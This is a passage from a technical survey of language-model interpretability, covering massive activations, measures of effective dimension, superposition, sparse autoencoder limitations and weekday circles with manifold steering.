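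*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that normalisation lets these values grow very large without much change to what the next block computes. However, while scaling up the whole activation leaves the block's input unchanged, enlarging one coordinate shrinks all the others after normalisation. At an attention sink this probably does little harm, because the position has little else to pass on. The size matters more in training, because the gradient that passes back through the normalisation is proportional to 1/‖h‖.

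Some coordinates are also unusually large at ordinary positions, though much less extreme. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) traced most of the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each parameter's update separately, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. They did not present this as a full explanation, as Guda notes in a post about his own study.

Large coordinates can badly distort cosine similarity. Suppose every activation has the value 100 in one coordinate, and the other coordinates form a vector of length 50 in an unrelated direction each time. The cosine similarity between two such activations is about

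100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

This corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between activations that share only a constant offset. The baseline angle of 34.6 degrees between prompts in *Latent Undertow* is close to what an offset of this relative size would produce. Subtracting the average activation before measuring angles removes this effect.

PCA usually subtracts the average, so a coordinate that is the same everywhere contributes no variance. But a coordinate that is large only at first tokens can contribute much of the variance when the data mix first tokens with others. Suppose each text has 1,024 tokens, and one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere. Its variance is about 1,000²/1,024 ≈ 977. If ordinary activations typically lie 31 from their average, all the other coordinates together have a variance of about 31² = 961. That one coordinate then accounts for about half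 of the total variance, and the first principal component only separates first tokens from the rest.

### Counting dimensions by variance

PCA gives each perpendicular direction a variance λᵢ, an eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix. The participation ratio turns the whole list into one number:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If n directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the result is n. Now let one direction hold half the variance, as in the example with the first token, while 4,095 others share the rest equally. With the total variance set to 1,

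PR = 1 / (0.5² + 4,095 × (0.5/4,095)²) ≈ 4

The data vary in all 4,096 directions, yet the ratio is 4, because squaring gives the largest eigenvalue nearly all the weight. Without that one direction it would be 4,095. Other common measures give very different answers for the same data:

| Measure | Dimensions in the example |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4 |
| exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is a direction's share of the summed variances | 128 |
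| The same formula, with shares of the summed standard deviations | about 3,900 |
| Directions needed to reach 99% of the variance | 4,015 |

A claim that activations have few dimensions therefore means little until you know which measure it uses. The first and third measures matter most here because the two main recent studies use them and appear to disagree.

All four measures describe the spread of the whole cloud of points. Nearest-neighbour methods instead estimate a local dimension, often called the intrinsic dimension. Some count how many neighbours lie within increasing distances of a point, as Robinson and colleagues did for token embeddings. Others use only the distances to a point's first and second nearest neighbours.

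Local dimension can be lower or higher than global dimension. A long curve that winds through the whole space has a local dimension of 1, but its participation ratio can be in the thousands. Two small, distant clusters have a participation ratio close to 1 even if each is a ball with hundreds of dimensions, because nearly all the variance lies along the line between them. Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because the number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

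Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in three OPT models, an older open family from Meta. It was of order 10 in all three, although the width rose from 1,024 to 4,096. Cheng and colleagues (2025) later found that intrinsic dimension varies with depth, with a high-dimensional phase in the intermediate layers. A local dimension of 10 may involve different directions around each activation, so ten fixed directions may not be enough to describe all the activations.

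### Attention outputs use about 60% of the space

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared what attention blocks add to the stream with the stream itself. For each model, they collected 10 million vectors, left out those with extreme norms, subtracted the average and computed the entropy measure based on standard deviations. Attention outputs had an effective dimension of about 60% of the width. The residual stream and the feedforward outputs were usually close to 90%. These are their results for middle layers:

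| Model and text | Width | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed English | 4,096 | 2,506 (61%) | 3,611 (88%) |
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 656 (85%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 990 (39%) |

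In two of the six rows, the residual stream has fewer effective dimensions than the attention outputs, so the 90% figure does not hold in general. Narrow data could explain this for computer code, but not for Qwen3-4B, whose texts were as varied as Llama's.

Each of Llama's 32 attention heads can write to at most 128 dimensions. Since 32 × 128 is exactly 4,096, the heads could fill the 4,096-dimensional residual stream only if their subspaces never overlapped. They do overlap, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* gives this as the reason attention outputs collapse into fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues also found that the matrix that combines the heads' results compresses them further.

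The collapse leaves many latents in sparse autoencoders unused. In one comparison at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, 90% of the latents trained on attention outputs never activated, compared with 7% of those trained on the residual stream. For a dictionary of a million latents, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of unused latents from 87% to below 1% by initializing the latents inside the subspace that the outputs use and changing the training algorithm. They do not explain exactly why low dimension produces unused latents.

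Measurements pooled over millions of tokens don't show how many dimensions a single text uses. In tailcalled's informal study of Llama 3 8B, one short text needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. Part of this limit comes from the text's length, since roughly 70 tokens and 32 layers give only about 2,300 vectors, which cannot span more dimensions than that. Pooling the layers also gives the late ones the most weight in ranking the directions, because norms grow with depth.

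tailcalled went on to compare the subspaces of four texts. If two texts use random subspaces of 1,886 dimensions each, we expect an overlap of 1,886²/4,096 ≈ 868, measured as the sum of squared cosines between the axes of one and the axes of the other. The actual overlaps matched this kind of prediction to within about 1%. tailcalled had expected more, since all English texts share a grammar, and called the outcome "kind of a null result". The subspaces were not meaningless, however. Confined to the subspace of a text about happiness and given no prompt, the model still produced broken sentences about being happy.

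### Where the prediction lies relative to the variance

How much activations vary along a direction need not tell us how much that direction affects the next token. Guda studied the relation in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using a decomposition of the activation at the last token of each prompt:

h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F

P is the component along the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts next. After P is removed, PCA across the prompts finds the directions in which their activations differ most. The top directions form D, the next group forms S, and F is everything else, which is about 99% or more of the dimensions. The participation ratio determines how many directions D and S contain, within fixed limits.

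On 224 short questions with one-word answers, D had a participation ratio of about 4 in the instruction-tuned models. On 96 story openings, it averaged 13.6. Even F had a ratio of only 33 to 65 on the short questions. None of these ratios rose with the model's width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192.

Guda interprets this as a narrow interface between the stream and the output, whose size does not depend on the model's width. The choice of prompts explains at least part of the result. The 224 prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, and the averages for 14 questions can differ in at most 13 dimensions. In follow-up experiments that Guda describes, rewording or cluttering the questions hardly changed the measured dimension, but including more distinct questions, with the number of prompts held fixed, increased it substantially. The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 90%,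 because they pooled 10 million varied tokens and used a measure that gives weight to small variances, whereas Guda used a few hundred prompts and a measure that gives small variances little weight.

Guda also measured the angle between the prediction direction and the main axes of variance, which averaged between 84 and 87 degrees across layers, depending on the prompts. Guda concludes that models keep the prediction apart from the directions that vary most, so that unrelated variation does not affect the choice of token. But a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to those axes. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine of its angle to a k-dimensional subspace is about √(k/d), which for d = 4,096 gives 88 degrees when k is 4 and 87 degrees when k is 12. Guda did not test random directions as anchors. If anything, 84 degrees is slightly closer to the high-variance axes than chance.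 At the final layer, the angle on the short questions fell to 73 degrees, which is also closer than chance, but only about 9% of the prediction direction's squared length lies along the main axes of variance there.

### Low variance does not mean low importance

Most low-variance directions of the residual stream contribute something to prediction, even if each contributes little. Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-variance directions in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of the model's performance remained, on a scale where an activation of zero scores 0% and the intact activation scores 100%. Reaching 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, but 96.9% for the residual stream, or about 3,970 of the 4,096.

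Guda perturbed each part of the decomposition at an early layer and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Scrambling F changed them by 2.85 on average, while randomly rotating D changed them by 0.05. This shows that F matters as a whole, but F has thousands of dimensions and D has about four. F also contains most of what all the prompts have in common, because PCA subtracts the average before finding D and S. Scrambling F therefore destroys that shared offset too, including any large coordinates that are constant across prompts.

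Halving F instead of scrambling it moved the probabilities by only 0.05, which Guda takes as evidence that direction matters more than magnitude. But scrambling is a larger change, typically moving a vector by 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times. F also probably makes up most of the activation, so halving it is close to halving the whole activation, which normalisation largely cancels.

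The high-variance directions had more influence per dimension. At about 70% of the model's depth, Guda rotated 12 high-variance directions of D at every step while the model continued a story, and the first generated token changed in 64% of cases. With 12 random directions, two thirds of the continuations stayed essentially the same. A single rotation of D at an early layer had much less effect. It turned D by about 102 degrees, but by the second-to-last layer D was within 2 degrees of its normal direction in all seven models that use all their weights for every token. Guda describes this as repair by the later layers, but some of it would happen without repair because later additions outgrow an early disturbance.

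Whether a direction counts as low-variance also depends on which activations are compared. Guda found the directions within F along which activations change most from one generated token to the next, and rotated 64 of them in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B. The output became incoherent in 92% of cases, compared with 2% to 9% for rotations of D, S, the top directions of F, or random directions. PCA across prompts had assigned these directions to the low-variance remainder, but activations vary strongly along them over the course of a text. Guda did not match the rotations for how far they moved the activation, so the exact ratio means little, but the models clearly depend on these directions.

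Variance measures how much a direction is used on average, but the direction's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Let g be the gradient of some output with respect to the activation. To first order, and ignoring correlations with other directions, a direction v with variance λ contributes λ(g · v)² to that output's variance. PCA ranks directions by λ alone. It also ranks rare features low, even when they are large. A feature that appears on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 10 has a variance of about 0.01, while a direction that fluctuates by 1 at every token has a variance of 1. PCA would rank the feature far below that direction, although the feature is ten times as large on the tokens where it appears.

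## How features share the space

Giving a whole dimension to a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 would be wasteful, because that dimension would be zero on the other 9,999. Superposition avoids this by letting features share dimensions, which works as long as only a few are active at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this in ordinary training.

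### Five features in two dimensions

Their toy network compresses a list x of n feature values to m numbers and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for each feature's importance:

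L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

With five features and two dimensions, how many features the network keeps depends on S. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as PCA would. When features are absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never keeps more than two, however sparse the features are.

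The loss of the network without a ReLU explains why. It behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature at full length, and the second rises with every overlap between directions. Adding a ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, its effect on the estimate of feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ). A negative overlap then adds no error, and a slightly negative offset bⱼ removes the effect of small positive overlaps too. The remaining error comes from features being active together, which sparsity makes rare.

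*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, at strength 1, and their directions are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ unless both features are present, in which case h and both outputs are zero. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

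A linear decoder gains much less from this arrangement. The best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A weak result from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing.

There is a limit to how many features can share. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some features and gave the others almost no length at all, although the features were statistically identical. Above a critical width, the network represented all 10,000. If k is the average number of active features, the critical width grows as

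k log(n/k)

with a constant of order 1 in front. So the number of features active at once matters far more than the total, which enters only through a logarithm.

### Interference among 65,536 directions

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, includes dictionaries of 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 dimensions, with 50 or 100 latents active per token. Suppose that a model's features really were like this, with random directions of length 1, and that 100 were active at strength 1. The activation is then the sum of 100 nearly perpendicular vectors and has a norm of about 10. Reading feature i with a dot product gives

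wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σₖ wᵢ · wₖ

where the sum runs over the other active features. Each overlap is random with a standard deviation of 1/64, so 100 of them add up to noise with a standard deviation of

√(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16

An active feature reads as 1 ± 0.16 and an inactive one as 0 ± 0.16. The two values are easy to tell apart for any single feature, but there are 65,436 inactive features. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 45 of them would be counted as active by mistake. A cut-off of 0.65 gives about one false alarm and one missed feature per activation.

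A cut-off or another nonlinear step is essential. The squared interference summed over all the inactive features is about 1,600, while the squared strengths of the active features sum to 100. Using the raw dot products to estimate every feature's strength would therefore give a much larger squared error than guessing zero for every feature.

The noise on one readout does not depend on how many features the dictionary holds, so with a billion random directions and 100 active, it would still be 0.16. But the cut-off would have to rise to 0.94 to keep false alarms down to about one, and about a third of the active features would then fall below it. A better decoder could still recover them. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width of about k², here 10,000, to guarantee recovery for every combination of k active features, ignoring logarithms and constants. A method that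 searches for the fewest features able to produce the activation needs a width of about k log(n/k), which is 650 for 65,536 features and 1,600 for a billion. Transformer blocks read the stream with a matrix followed by a nonlinearity, so they probably separate features more like the cut-off does than like the optimal search.

Features in a real model also differ in strength, and strong ones cause more interference. One feature at strength 10 adds as much noise to the other readouts as 100 features at strength 1.

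### Why most of the space is far from any sparse combination

There are about 2^1,075 ways to choose 100 active features from 65,536. Across many texts, these combinations spread variance over the whole space, even if each activation contains few features. This can explain why Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has an effective dimension near 90% of its width.

Each choice, however, spans a subspace of only 100 dimensions, so a random point has on average 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of its squared length in any one of them. Some of the 2^1,075 subspaces will fit the point much better than average, but the chance that a given one contains more than about 37% of the point's squared length is below 2^−1,075. For nearly every point, then, the best choice of 100 features leaves at least 63% of the squared length unexplained, and the nearest sparse combination is at least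 79% of the point's own length away.

In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim calls activation space "spiky" for this reason. In his example, a three-dimensional space has eight features. If exactly two can be active at once, all activations lie on 28 planes through the origin, and the rest of the space is empty. In a real model the limit would be softer. He suggests perhaps 80 to 120 active features, in which case activations would lie in a union of subspaces with about that many dimensions.

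Heimersheim draws three predictions from this. Moving in a straight line from one activation to another should quickly leave the region that natural activations occupy. Steering should also leave that region unless the steering vector is a combination of active feature directions. A linear probe for one feature should return only interference noise on most tokens and a clearly larger value on the few where the feature is active.

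How quickly interpolation leaves the allowed region depends on whether we count active features or measure distance from a sparse combination. If two activations from the worked example share no active features, their midpoint has 200 features active at half strength, and the best 100 account for only about half of its squared length. A tenth of the way from one activation to the other, 200 features are also active, but the new ones account for little more than 1% of the squared length. That point is already off-distribution by feature count, though it is still very close to a sparse combination.

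The prediction for steering also seems too strict in one respect. Adding the direction of a single inactive feature raises the number of active features from 100 to 101, well within Heimersheim's own tolerance. This doesn't apply to a random direction, which takes a great many features to build.

Heimersheim names two observations that do not fit this picture. The first is that probes usually give non-negligible scores on most tokens, instead of noise with occasional peaks. He suggests that a probe may pick up several features at once, or that the feature really is active throughout the texts people test. The offset that all activations share could also contribute, since it adds the same amount to every score. The second is that models tolerate sizeable perturbations of their activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, random perturbations changed the output less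 when applied to real activations than when applied to random ones, even though the perturbed points should lie well outside every allowed subspace.

### Related features have related directions

The worked example assumes random directions, but directions in real dictionaries depart from this systematically. As a commenter on the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out, latents with similar meanings have similar directions, so their overlaps reflect meaning as well as lack of room. In another reply to the post, one of the researchers who found that the days of the week form a circle explains that they did so by grouping latents by cosine similarity.

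Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a toy network like the one above on inputs that each recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. These features are correlated, and overlap between correlated features can help the network reconstruct its input. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together and their directions overlap, an input containing "December" also adds to the network's output for "Christmas", which is usually correct.

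Sharing directions in this way also needs smaller weights. A network that keeps features apart and filters out the interference needs a squared length of about 1 for each feature, so the total grows with the number of features, whereas projecting the features onto their m main directions of variation needs a total of only m. Ordinary training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the second solution. In the experiments, words of similar meaning formed distinct clusters when m was 200. The clusters weakened when m was 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

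In this account, interference depends on the text's topic, rather than being random noise of size 0.16. A feature that is absent from a text but related to its topic will have a raised readout on most of its tokens. This could be one reason probe scores look more continuous than Heimersheim's picture predicts, though nobody has shown this in a language model. Activations from related texts would also lie in overlapping subspaces, so a straight line between them would not necessarily pass through such empty space.

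### How many latents are active

SAE researchers use L₀ to mean the average number of latents active at a token. Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists an L₀ of 80 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Heimersheim infers from SAEs on GPT-2 that the model can represent about 30 to 100 features at a time.

Such numbers mostly reflect the researcher's choices rather than facts about the model. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs with 50 and with 100 active latents for the same layers of the same model, because its training method keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Other methods penalise active latents and let the number vary from token to token, but the researcher still sets the penalty or a target.

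The data do limit which choices work well. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. Doubling the number hardly changed how much variance the SAEs explained, but it generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. The additional latents must therefore have captured low-variance parts of the activation that the model uses.

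A larger dictionary often divides one broad latent into several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, some latents promote tokens that begin with "B" and others only those that begin with "Br". A narrow latent can also take over part of a broad latent's activity, so the broad one fails to activate where it should. He et al. suggest both effects as reasons why, for attention outputs, a dictionary of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 with the same L₀.

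The count varies even when the dictionary size is fixed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates dictionaries of about 64,000 latents for Qwen3-8B, trained on data sets that differ in size and selection. In one group, L₀ ranged from 63 to 87, while every SAE preserved 97% to 99% of the model's performance by a standard measure. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs that work equally well can contain different features.

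### Dense latents

With 80 of 16,000 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.5% of tokens, but some are active far more often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and some are active on 50%. Many researchers had suspected that dense latents were a flaw of SAE training.

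To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not reduce their number. These results are good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, although they do not show that each dense latent matches one feature.

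Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair should be counted as one feature.

Some dense latents track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. Others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from function words, or promote next tokens that start with a certain letter. A group of paired latents in the middle layers appears to track which of a text's topics is current. The same pair might separate a casino from its prospective buyers in one text and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along these pairs often moved the continuation towards the topic the latent had marked in that text, so what these directions represent may depend on context.

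At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the output logits. Sun and colleagues found that removing one pair of these latents concentrated the model's predictions on fewer tokens. The effect shrank substantially when they held RMSNorm's scaling factor fixed, so the pair seems to adjust the model's confidence through normalisation.

Together, these categories cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Still, dense latents change the union-of-subspaces picture. If a set of directions is in use on a large share of tokens, the subspaces all share those dimensions, and the sparse part of an activation is added to the dense part. A probe along one of these directions would give graded scores on nearly every token, as Heimersheim observed.

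### What SAEs fail to rebuild

No SAE reproduces activations exactly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one dictionary for all layers of a model, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active at a time. They measured the share of variance it left unexplained and how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activation:

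| Model | Variance unexplained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 small | 9% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 0.35 |

Llama has the largest unexplained share of variance but the smallest increase in loss, so explained variance is a poor measure of how much useful content an SAE has captured.

A good reconstruction also does not show that activations are sums of sparse features. Thirty-two latents explain 70% to 92% of the variance, compared with at most 37% for random points, but clustering can also explain much of the variance without summing features. In a weekend experiment on Pythia-70M, Heimersheim replaced each activation with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres, which amounts to an SAE with a single active latent. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, similar to basic SAEs, though better ones often exceed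 90%. If the variance were spread evenly over Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, 16,000 centres could explain no more than about 4% of it. The high figures show that activations are concentrated in clusters or in a few directions, which helps any method of compression.

Massive activations exaggerate this. If a single coordinate holds half the variance and an SAE reproduces it perfectly, then an SAE that leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained leaves 20% of the variance in the other coordinates unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore reports error on total variance and error on content separately for 44 published SAEs.

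In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the SAE's error, the part of an activation it fails to reconstruct, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the vector's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's size explained 70% to 95% of its variance. The contribution of any features missing from the SAE's dictionary ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover much of it from the activation. The predictable part therefore probably consists largely of features the SAE has not learned.

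In the middle layers, with L₀ held constant, the remainder stayed about the same size even as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. New SAEs trained on it reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret. It also raises the model's loss in proportion to its size. Little of it seems to come from the encoder having to choose the active latents in one step, since replacing that step with a more careful search reduced the remainder only slightly. Engels and colleagues consider the possibility that activations contain components that are not sparse sums of single directions, which a larger dictionary of the same kind would never capture.

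An SAE's error also depends on its training text. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text leave a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs do, and less of that error is linearly predictable. General-purpose SAEs apparently use their latents for more common features and leave out specialised ones.

### Why an SAE cannot count a model's features

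The number of latents is a setting, but one might hope that a large enough dictionary would use only as many as the model has features. Reconstruction and sparsity do not ensure this. Suppose features a and b always appear together at equal strength s. Then

s wₐ + s w_b = s (wₐ + w_b)

and one latent along wₐ + w_b rebuilds the activation just as well as two, while keeping L₀ lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together. Splitting pushes the count the other way. If texts in French differ slightly in their activations depending on the subject, an SAE with latents to spare can reduce its error by using one for French law and another for French cooking, even if the model has a single feature for French. The number of latents in use is therefore neither a lower nor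 an upper limit on the number of features.

The sparsity setting, L₀, can also distort which features an SAE finds. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and found that they learn incorrect latents when L₀ is set wrong. Nobody knows the right L₀ for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Its activations are sparse sums by construction, so it can show whether an SAE recovers features from such sums, but not whether a language model's activations have that structure.

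Heimersheim also raises the possibility that an SAE finds features of its training text rather than of the model. An SAE trained on a model's activations for Wikipedia articles might devote a latent to the citation format even if the model had never seen Wikipedia, because doing so helps compression. Good scores on the usual tests do not rule this out. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Heimersheim would prefer evidence that does not depend on the choice of text, such as the model responding differently when an activation moves along a supposed feature direction than when it moves along an arbitrary one.

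## Features that form curves and surfaces

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, along which a feature can only be stronger or weaker. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which keeps all neighbouring days together. A single direction cannot do this, because a line with the days in order puts one pair of neighbours, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

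### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped an SAE's latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. In one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Another group contained the months and, in GPT-2, a third contained the years of the 20th century. The first principal component usually measured how active the whole group was, and the next two contained the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

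A circle needs two coordinates, which might be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because x² + y² = 1 means that x determines y up to its sign, and at most points neither coordinate is zero. Real activations fit these definitions only roughly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on how irreducible they were. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable groups, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

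Suppose day k lies at angle θₖ = 2πk/7 on a circle of radius r. A dot product with a unit vector at angle φ gives

r cos(θₖ − φ)

A readout that peaks at Wednesday therefore gives Tuesday and Thursday the same score. No single steering vector can shift every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is nearly opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, at an angle of 154 degrees. The seven steps sum to zero, so a difference of means computed over the whole week would also be zero.

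A model may have a circle without using it. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", while Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In these two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the weekday token to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results suggest that the model uses the angle around the circle to identify the day.

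### Why a straight line cuts through the middle

If two points on a circle are an angle θ apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance

r cos(θ/2)

from the centre. This is 90% of the radius for neighbouring days, 62% for days two apart and 22% for days three apart. The line from January to July passes through the centre itself, where there is no angle to read.

Even if a model used only the angle, a straight path would pass quickly through the intermediate days. On the line from Monday to Thursday, only the middle 29% is closer in angle to Tuesday or Wednesday than to either end, compared with two thirds of the path along the circle.

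Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four tasks with ordered answers: adding days to a weekday, months to a month, letters to a letter, and years to a person's age. For each task, they

1. collected the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA;
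2. averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gave one centroid per answer;
3. fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve through all the centroids in order, and closed it into a loop for weekdays and months.

The resulting curve is an activation manifold. They fitted a second curve in the same way to the model's outputs, using the square roots of the probability of each answer and of the total probability of all other tokens. They then tested whether distances along the activation manifold, or straight-line distances in activation space, correlate with distances along the output curve.

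The steering experiment used 50 points on a path from one centroid to another. Each point replaced the model's activation on 16 prompts, and the distances between the resulting outputs and the output curve were added up. A lower total means that the outputs stayed closer to those the model produces without intervention.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Same, straight line | Straying of outputs, along the curve | Same, straight line |
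|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

If two curves pass through the same answers in the same order, with roughly even spacing, distances along one will match distances along the other whatever their shapes. The correlations of 0.999 are therefore weak evidence about their geometry. The low correlations for straight-line distance are more informative, because they show that the curve for ages bends so much that straight-line distance hardly reflects the difference in age.

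### Why the answers jump

Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent answers, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Few layers remain after layer 28, and if we ignore them and the normalisation, mixing two activations mixes their logits in the same proportions. Suppose the logits for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 10, 5, 3 and 2 at Monday's centroid, and 2, 3, 5 and 10 at Thursday's. Halfway between, they are 6, 4, 4 and 6, so the top answer changes from Monday to Thursday without ever being Tuesday or Wednesday. The highest logit has also dropped from 10 to 6, so unrelated tokens whose logits stay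 at 5 get a much larger share of the probability.

The steering comparison is flawed, however, because the two methods differed in more than the shape of the path. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, whereas straight steering replaced the whole activation.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both paths to the same 64 dimensions. The curve's advantage nearly disappeared. For weekdays, the outputs strayed by 0.1014 on the straight path and 0.1011 on the curve (the scale differs from that of the table above). The curve did slightly better for letters and slightly worse for months and ages. Neither method steered weekdays well. Only 29% of the paths ended with the intended day as the top token, and a weekday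 was the top token at 4% to 5% of the points along the way. It is still unknown how much of the original gap comes from the shape of the path.

Another result from Wurgaft and colleagues avoids this problem. They chose a path along the output curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce that path. The activation paths they found lay closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. They compared all the activation paths in the same subspace.

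### Surfaces

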